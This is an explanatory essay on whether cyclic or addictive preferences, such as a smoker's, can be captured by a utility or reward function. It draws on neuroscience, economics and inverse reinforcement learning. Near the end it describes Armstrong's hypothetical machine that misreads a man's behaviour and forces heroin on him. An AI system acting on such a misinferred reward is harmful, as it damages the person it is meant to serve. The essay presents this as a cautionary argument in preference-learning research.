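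If people can want one option more but like another more, it matters whether a reward function measures wanting or liking. Suppose a smoker would get 5 units of pleasure from a walk and 2 from a cigarette, but wants the cigarette twice as much as the walk. A function that measures pleasure predicts that she will take the walk, while one that measures wanting predicts that she will smoke. The second fits her behaviour better, but it doesn't measure what she enjoys.

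However, wanting may not fit on the same scale as a person's other motives. Holton and Berridge think that an addictive desire is more like an intention than like one consideration among many, because it leads to action unless the person stops it. People can stop it, at least for a while. Smokers wait until their flight has landed, and pilots who will lose their jobs if they fail a drug test are very good at staying clean. But if craving bypasses the comparison of costs and benefits, a smoker's behaviour depends both on how much she values each option and on whether she compares them.

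### Does the brain have a single scale of value?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values, but argue that it usually chooses without doing so. Many neuroscientists believe that the brain puts all options on a common scale of value, so that it can compare an apple with a holiday. If that scale were fixed and people always chose the option with the highest value, their preferences would be transitive.

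Hayden and Niv argue that simple rules can explain much of what people do. Someone choosing between two flats can compare the rents and, if one is clearly cheaper, take it without giving either flat an overall score. They point out that simple rules can also produce stable cycles, as the rules for choosing lunches and job applicants did.

Brain recordings are also weaker evidence for a common currency than they seem. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, some cells fire more when an animal expects a better reward. But in a study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward B when the alternative was a better reward A, and strongly when it was a worse reward C. A cell that measured B's value on a fixed scale would have responded equally in both cases. Other researchers have found responses that depended less on the alternative, and cells might also adjust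 their sensitivity to the range of rewards on offer. Hayden and Niv think the simpler explanation is that the cells signal a preference between the options rather than the value of each.

They also describe how an animal could learn to choose well without learning what each option is worth. Some reinforcement-learning programs store only a tendency to take each action, and strengthen it when the result is better than expected. If four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a program may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is one of the best, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

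An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn like this. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then had to choose between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the punishment pair. They tended to choose the one from the punishment pair, even though an option that sometimes wins is better than one that sometimes loses. They had learned to choose that option in its original pair and to avoid the reward option in its own.

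This result does not show a cycle. If each option carries a fixed tendency from its original pair, those tendencies are numbers, so they rank the options consistently, though in a different order from the rewards. A learner that stored a separate tendency for every pair could choose in a cycle, but with enough experience of each pair it would learn to pick the more rewarding option, which would end the cycle. Hayden and Niv's case therefore removes one reason to expect transitive choices, but it does not show that people's choices are often intransitive.

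Research on rats and cocaine provides more direct evidence against a single scale. In experiments Redish describes, rats had to press a lever more times for each dose than for the last, and they pressed more for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin. But when the same rats could choose between a lever for each, most chose the saccharin. He suggests that working for a reward and choosing between two rewards involve different decision systems, which value cocaine differently.

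These results would imply a cycle if the rats' preferences stayed the same in both tests. Suppose a rat will press 300 times for cocaine but not for saccharin. It then prefers 300 presses with cocaine to doing nothing, and prefers doing nothing to 300 presses with saccharin. If it also prefers 300 presses with saccharin to 300 presses with cocaine, its preferences form a cycle. But the experiments did not offer that last choice. A rat that has been earning cocaine for an hour is also in a different state from one that is choosing between two levers. To test for a cycle, an experimenter would have to offer all three choices to rats in the same state.

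Hayden and Niv propose a direct test of the common currency idea. If cells encode value on a fixed scale, an offer of two 0.05 ml juice rewards should produce the same response as an offer of one 0.10 ml reward, even if the animal has never seen that combination before. They knew of no one who had tried this.

### Reward as the relief of a need

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, raise a more basic problem, which they call the reward paradox. A program that learns a video game receives its score from the game, but an animal that eats an apple receives only the taste, and its brain has to work out how rewarding that is. The reward also depends on the animal's condition, since a hamburger is worth more to a hungry person than to someone who is full, nervous about an exam or vegetarian.

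A model by Keramati and Gutkin offers a solution, which Juechems and Summerfield adopt and extend from bodily needs to goals such as money and status. Each need has a level θᵢ and an ideal level θᵢ*. In one version of the model, the animal's overall distance from its ideal state is

δ = √[ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² ],

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance. (Here δ is a distance and not Redish's prediction error.)

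Suppose a smoker is 4 units below her ideal level of nicotine and 3 below her ideal level of food. Her distance from her ideal state is √(16 + 9) = 5. The table shows what she would gain from a cigarette that provides 4 units of nicotine or a sandwich that provides 3 units of food.

| Her state | Reward from a cigarette | Reward from a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Short of nicotine and food | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
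| Short of food only | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

She prefers the cigarette at first, but after smoking it she prefers the sandwich, because a second cigarette would take her 4 units above her ideal level. One formula explains both preferences. If she has the cigarette and the sandwich, the rewards add up to 5 in either order, because without discounting the total depends only on her starting and final states. Any series of actions that returns her to her original state therefore earns a total of 0.

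The brain could track each need separately and still calculate a single reward from all of them, so having several needs doesn't rule out a single scale. Juechems and Summerfield stress the separate needs more than the single reward, and suggest that animals choose according to whichever need is currently greatest. But that rule can't produce a cycle in a fixed state either, because the animal would judge every option by the same need. A cycle requires a person to compare different pairs of options in different ways, as Tversky's students did when they ignored small differences in the chance of winning.

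In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and earned money according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices depended both on how many animals each offer contained and on which animal they were short of. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked the imbalance, and activity in another tracked how far each choice corrected it. These results fit the model, but because the payment rule rewarded balance, people who cared only about money would also have tried to keep the numbers equal.

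Related models describe some drug-taking well. Redish cites Tsibulsky and Norman, who explain how often rats press a lever for cocaine by assuming that the rats keep the drug level in their bodies near a target. When each press delivers less cocaine, the rats press more often. Keramati and colleagues later added learning to the model, because a fixed target did not explain how rats' behaviour changed when they had more access to the drug. Other researchers propose that long-term use moves the target, so a user needs the drug just to feel normal.

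Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that need reduction can't fully explain reward. Animals keep eating after an experimenter puts food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Relapse long after withdrawal is also hard to explain as relieving a need, unless the target level of the drug stays high for years.

The model would also fail to describe anyone whose preferences are cyclic at a single moment. If Portmore's smoker knew how far each plan would leave her from her ideal state, she could rank the plans by that distance, and there would be some number of cigarettes after which she preferred to quit.

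## If no single function fits, what does describe the behaviour, and what does the person want?

Choices that form a cycle can still follow a pattern. A woman who always takes one cigarette over none, twenty over one and none over twenty is easy to predict, although no utility function describes her choices. Researchers describe people like her with several rankings and a rule for combining or switching between them. This may be enough to predict what she will do, but it doesn't determine what she wants if the rankings disagree.

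### A vote among three concerns

Suppose the woman with the packet of twenty wants to enjoy herself without much harm, wants nicotine, and hates being left wanting more. She can rank her possible evenings consistently by any one of these three concerns.

| Concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment without much harm | one | none | twenty |
| Nicotine | twenty | one | none |
| Not being left wanting more | none | twenty | one |

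One cigarette is worst for the last concern because it arouses a craving without satisfying it. If she picks whichever of two evenings is better for at least two concerns, she prefers one cigarette to none, twenty to one, and none to twenty. The dieter with the sundae chose in a cycle for the same reason. The smoker can have all these preferences before she smokes anything, so a change in her state doesn't explain them.

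The voting rule also predicts that when all three evenings are available, her choice will depend on the order in which she compares them, because no evening beats both of the others. If she first compares one with none, she chooses one, then switches to twenty. If she first compares none with twenty, she chooses none, then switches to one. An experimenter could test the rule by changing the order of the comparisons, which would not affect the choice of someone with a single ranking.

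### How many rankings does it take?

An observer who can add rankings freely can explain any behaviour, much as one who can split options freely can. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, propose counting the rankings. Their observer knows what someone would choose from every possible menu, and looks for the fewest rankings that make each choice the best item on its menu according to at least one of them. One ranking is enough for someone with a utility function.

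One of their examples is a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The explanation is convincing because the diner may judge the quality of the steak by whether frog's legs are on the menu.

Two rankings also fit the choices of the woman with the packet. Suppose she smokes one cigarette when all three evenings are available. The ranking one ≻ none ≻ twenty accounts for all her choices except twenty over one, which the ranking twenty ≻ one ≻ none accounts for. These are the rankings she had before and after her first cigarette. But two rankings can fit any pattern of choices among three options, so the fit alone is no evidence that she has these two.

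Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are enough for N options. To construct them, take an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For every other option a, write a ranking with a first and b second. When she chooses a, the ranking that starts with a explains it. When she chooses b, some option x must be missing from the menu, so b is the highest available option in the ranking that starts with x.

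They also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings. Nine rankings can therefore fit any choices among ten options, even if the person chose from each menu at random.

Behaviour that needs many rankings can still be simple to describe. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest of N wines needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is four for a list of 16. Someone who always votes for the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs close to the maximum number of rankings when there are many candidates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting rankings is a crude test. A good explanation must also include a simple rule for when each ranking applies, such as "after the first cigarette" for the smoker.

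The same problem affects models that combine several utility functions in every choice, as the voting rule combines three concerns. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies a broad class of these and shows that, under one further assumption, at most five "reasons" are generally needed for every "mistake". A modeller could therefore explain ten mistakes with no more than fifty utility functions, but would learn little from doing so.

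### Two selves at the supermarket

Many accounts of addiction use just two rankings. Schelling described a smoker as two people competing for control, one who wants to live long and stay healthy and another who "adores tobacco". *The cigarette smoker as two-self economic man* (Harris, Gerstenblüth and Triunfo, 2018) uses this idea to interpret the researchers' experiment with cigarette packets in Montevideo. They suggest that the self who wants to quit recognises that all the packets may be equally dangerous, while the self who wants to smoke is willing to believe that some are safer. They also cite Richard Thaler's observation that many smokers ration themselves by buying single packets instead of cheaper cartons.

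Explanations that give a person two selves are easy to invent after the fact. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2019), in *A new year, a new you?*, tested a version of the idea on food, using records from 3,645 people in Britain who lived alone and scanned the groceries they brought home between 2005 and 2011. Because they lived alone, a change in what they bought was unlikely to mean that someone else had chosen the groceries.

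On average, people got 48 per cent of their calories from healthy foods. This share varied about as much from month to month for the same person (a standard deviation of 10.0 percentage points) as it did between people (9.5 points). Diets were healthiest in January and worsened over the year. The median person's share was about 5 points lower in the last quarter than in the first, which is also the difference between normal-weight and obese people in the sample.

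In the model, each person has a healthy self, who cares only about healthy foods, and an unhealthy self, who cares only about the rest. Together they choose the affordable basket that maximises

μ·u_h(healthy foods) + (1 − μ)·u_l(unhealthy foods),

where μ is the healthy self's bargaining weight. If μ never changed, this would be an ordinary utility function. The model differs only in allowing μ to change from month to month, so the same person can buy more fruit in January than in November at the same prices.

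Each self should then spend its own part of the budget consistently. Cherchye and colleagues sorted the groceries into 85 kinds of food and tested each person separately, using conditions equivalent to GARP. Almost 20 per cent of people fitted the two-selves model exactly, nearly twice as many as fitted a single utility function over all the foods. For the others, adjusting the budgets by about 1 per cent on average removed the inconsistencies. The two-selves model fitted better than the single function for about two-thirds of the sample.

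Part of this advantage may come from the method. For each person, Cherchye and colleagues chose the line between healthy and unhealthy foods that made the purchases fit the model best. The single utility function has no such line to adjust. Most people's purchases fit the model closely but not exactly, so the results support it as an approximation.

The model also doesn't explain most changes in the balance between the selves. Prices, food budgets, advertising and weather accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in how people divided their spending between healthy and unhealthy food. (The abstract of Cherchye and colleagues' published version (2020) gives the figure as about one-fifth.) The unexplained variation was larger among younger people and poorer people, and slightly larger among those who said they were impulsive. An observer who can learn μ only from what someone buys in a month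 can't use it to predict that month's shopping.

These shoppers have one consistent ranking of baskets in any given month, so the model describes preferences that change over time but not preferences that form a cycle at a single moment. A smoker who chooses by a vote among separate concerns needs a different model, although both models divide the person into parts.

### Choices that a cue triggers

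Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, explain addicts' choices under craving without assuming a second preference ranking. In their model, a person is in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode, she considers all her options and their consequences. In the hot mode, she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. Cues associated with past use, such as a familiar bar, can trigger the hot mode, and are more likely to do so the more she has used the drug.

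They argue that cues direct an addict's attention to the drug and the high, so she may not consider other options or may overlook the consequences, even if her preferences stay the same. The economist George Loewenstein also distinguishes hot and cold modes, but he assumes that people in the hot mode follow a false utility function.

In a constructed example, a woman who has recently quit smoking can walk home past her old bar or take a longer route. If she passes the bar, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will trigger the hot mode and she will smoke. In the cold mode, she values an evening without smoking at 10 and an evening with smoking at 4, and the longer walk makes either evening worth 1 less. Passing the bar is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 to her and the longer route is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so she takes the longer route.

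Her choice of route shows that she would rather not smoke. If she had passed the bar and smoked, her smoking would have shown nothing about her preferences. To find out what an addict wants, an observer using this model sets aside the choices made in the hot mode and fits a utility function to the others, including precautions such as entering a clinic or taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol very unpleasant.

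If the chance of a trigger is only 10 per cent, passing the bar is worth 9.4, so she accepts the risk and smokes on about one evening in ten. An observer who counted every cigarette as a preference would wrongly conclude that she sometimes prefers smoking. The model also allows for people who choose a drug in the cold mode. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, say that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue.

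The model can also remove the cycle from the preferences of the woman with the packet. Even a small taste of a drug can act as a cue. If her first cigarette puts her in the hot mode, smoking the other nineteen does not show that she prefers twenty to one. Her remaining preferences, one over none and none over twenty, are consistent. Portmore's smoker is harder to explain this way, because she compares complete plans on a single morning, when there may be no cue.

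Bernheim and Rangel support their model with evidence about quitting. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, perhaps because they met fewer familiar cues at home. A recovering addict is also less likely to give in to a strong craving if someone reminds him of the consequences. He already knows them, so the reminder seems to work by redirecting his attention.

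This evidence suggests that cues affect behaviour, but it does not show that every choice a cue triggers is a mistake. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the woman may have smoked that evening because resisting temptation would have been worse. An observer who sees only that she smoked can't tell whether she gave in to a strong temptation or failed to consider her preferences at all. If the observer can label any choice that doesn't fit as "hot", the remaining choices will always look consistent.

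To avoid this, the observer needs evidence of the hot mode besides the choice itself. For example, an experimenter could decide in advance which cues should trigger the hot mode, then vary those cues while keeping the options the same. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* develops a later two-self model of cues and gives conditions for testing it using choices together with other kinds of data.

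Whether the triggered choices are mistakes also matters for policy. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a tax makes the mistake more expensive but doesn't stop anyone in the hot mode from using the drug. They find that subsidising an addictive drug is sometimes the best policy, even though people use too much of it, and that banning it may be better than taxing it.

### What a walk past a doughnut shop reveals

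Computer scientists face a similar problem when they write programs that use people's behaviour to infer what they want. A common method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds the reward function that best explains someone's behaviour. Researchers who use it usually assume that people choose the best option, apart from random errors. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, the program may therefore infer that she values smoking, even if it predicts her behaviour well.

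*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that also considers false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The paper's main example is an imaginary woman, Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the same doughnut chain was closer to where she started.

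If Alice had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if she had wanted the café when she reached the shop, she would have kept walking. A program that assumes consistent preferences can explain her route only as a random error, but the route makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee the temptation.

To see why, suppose a doughnut gives Alice 8 units of pleasure when she reaches the shop and −4 one step later, when she feels ill. The café gives her 2 units when she arrives and 6 one step later. The café is three steps beyond the doughnut shop, and she divides each amount by 1 + d, where d is the number of steps until she receives it.

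| Where she is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the doughnut shop | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6.0 | 1.7 |

The program infers that the café is worth more to her than the doughnut before discounting, since she set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have resisted the doughnut.

Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues gave their program three walks by the same person, who ended up at a doughnut shop on two of them and took a detour like this to the café on the other. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as an error. Their own model, which allowed for time inconsistency, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

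The program reaches this number by Bayes' rule. If θ stands for a complete description of a person, including her utilities, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make errors, then

P(θ | her choices) ∝ P(her choices | θ) × P(θ).

How probable each description is depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicted the choices. Suppose there are only two descriptions, equally plausible at first. If the person prefers the café but is easily tempted, her choices on the three walks have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. If she prefers doughnuts but sometimes makes errors, they have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.10 for the café and about 0.04 for doughnuts, so the probability that she prefers the café is 0.71.

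The answer depends on how often we expect people to make errors. If the doughnut lover makes more errors, so that her walks have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.8, the probability that the person prefers the café falls to 0.51. The same is true of Evans and colleagues' model, where the probability rose above 0.59 when they made large random errors less likely from the start.

They also showed the three walks to 50 people, 54 per cent of whom inferred that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is consistent with an even split. In another experiment, people saw only one walk and did not know what the walker believed. These participants explained the walk by temptation less often than by simple preferences or false beliefs; for example, the walker may not have known that the closer doughnut shop was open.

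The walks were imaginary, so these experiments compare the program's inferences with people's guesses, not with what anyone wanted. Evans and colleagues say that future work needs a better standard. They also define a person's preferences as her utilities before discounting. Their program can therefore infer that someone prefers the café in this sense, but it can't show that the patient ranking is the one that counts, because they assumed that.

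### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that programs like this can't avoid making such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives her goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, and looks for a pair such that

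p(R) = π.

For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the behaviour that the observer sees. A woman who smokes whenever she can might have any of these combinations of goals and planning:

| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | Chooses the best option | Smokes |
| Not to smoke | Chooses the worst option | Smokes |
| Nothing in particular | Smokes regardless of any reward | Smokes |

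All three make the same predictions, so watching her for longer would not help. Putting her in new situations would not help either, because the policy already covers what she would do in them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what she wants. Suppose we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. We can work out a person's policy from the true account of her goals and errors, so that account can't be much simpler than the policy. But an absurd account, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does, and plans perfectly", needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. The true account therefore can't be much simpler than the absurd one, and may be more complicated.

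The proof shows that we can't rule out the absurd accounts from behaviour alone. We also need assumptions, such as that people usually want what they say they want, or that regret is evidence of a mistake. Evans and colleagues assumed that people discount hyperbolically and that a person's preferences are their utilities before discounting. Such assumptions are often reasonable, and people rely on them whenever they try to understand each other.

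Armstrong illustrates the danger with heroin. Suppose a machine meant to satisfy a man's preferences can either force heroin on him or leave him alone. If it forces the drug on him, he will desperately seek more, and if it leaves him alone, he will mildly avoid it. One utility function that fits his behaviour in both cases assigns him a strong desire for heroin once he has had it and a mild desire to avoid it otherwise.

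If a function assigns 2 to satisfying the strong desire and 1 to satisfying the mild one, a machine that maximises it will force heroin on him. On another account, he always wants to avoid heroin, but the drug stops him from acting on that desire. A machine that used this account would leave him alone. His behaviour fits both accounts equally well, so the machine can't learn which to use by observing him.

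### Whose ranking counts?

Most people would trust the preferences the man had before the injection and say he did not want the heroin. Many economists similarly favour what people would choose in a calm state. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On this view, the woman's wish to hide the packet shows what she wants, and her wish to finish it is an error.

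Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell, whose true preferences economists can recover by removing the shell's effects. They object that the approach doesn't explain how this inner agent thinks or why its preferences should be consistent.

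One of their examples is Read and van Leeuwen's finding that hungry people ordered more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just had lunch. Being hungry today seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the two sets of choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues also imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, but has perfect memory, intelligence and self-control, and knows everything in every database. They ask whether the cake's position would affect SuperReasoner's choice too. If the position makes Joe feel like eating cake without misleading him, better reasoning would not necessarily remove the effect.

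They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can reasonably assume she wanted to pay less. We can rank those options by price, however she sees them. We have no similar way to rank an apple above a Mars bar unless we decide that health matters more than pleasure.

Smoking seems to lie between these cases. Many smokers already know the main facts (94 per cent of Harris and colleagues' sample agreed that smoking causes lung cancer), so more information might not change what they choose. But Bernheim and Rangel report that addicts sometimes describe a choice as a mistake even while they are making it. This is a better reason to discount the choice than inconsistency alone, because the judgement comes from the addict rather than from an economist's idea of a rational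 person.

People can also misjudge their future needs when they are calm. The heroin patients in Badger's experiment valued a future dose more when they were craving. That dose would arrive when their regular dose was overdue, so the patients who were craving may have had a better idea of how much they would need it. Similarly, a smoker who gives away her cigarettes at breakfast is more patient than she will be in the evening, but she may have forgotten how unpleasant the evening will be.

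We also shouldn't automatically trust the craving self just because it knows how craving feels. Someone craving may have just as much trouble imagining how she will feel tomorrow. Each self has information the other may neglect, so it would help to ask what she would choose if she could remember both states clearly. But there may be no single answer, since how she feels when we ask can affect how much weight she gives each memory.

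Another approach counts only the preferences that a person's choices never contradict. Bernheim (2008) discusses a proposal he developed with Rangel that defines welfare by choices instead of by hidden goals. It counts x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose the woman with the packet chooses one over none, twenty over one, and none over twenty, and takes one when all three are available. The proposal ranks one above none and none above twenty. It does not rank one against twenty, because she chooses one from the full menu but twenty when those are the only two options. A ranking of this kind can never contain a cycle, because if every option in a set were worse than another in the same set, she could never choose any of them, and she has to choose something.

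The proposal avoids cycles, but it often leaves options unranked. If a smoker sometimes chooses to smoke and sometimes chooses not to, neither option ranks as better for her. An observer could rank them by discarding the choices she made while craving, but would then have to defend treating those choices as mistakes. People's reports of their own well-being may help with this. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* argues that such reports can help us work out what people would choose if they were correctly informed, although choice remains the basis for judging welfare.

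One can also reject the search for the right ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that some of those values may not be comparable on a single scale. The paper proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. The system would then not have to work out a single utility function for each user.

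The woman's flatmate can do something similar. Suppose he has hidden the packet at her request, and at ten in the evening she asks for it back. He doesn't need to know which self is the real one if they agreed beforehand what he should do. They might agree that he will keep the packet until the morning unless she is in serious distress, and that she can change the rule on any day when she hasn't smoked. This agreement favours her calm preferences but allows for the possibility that she has misjudged how bad the evening will be.
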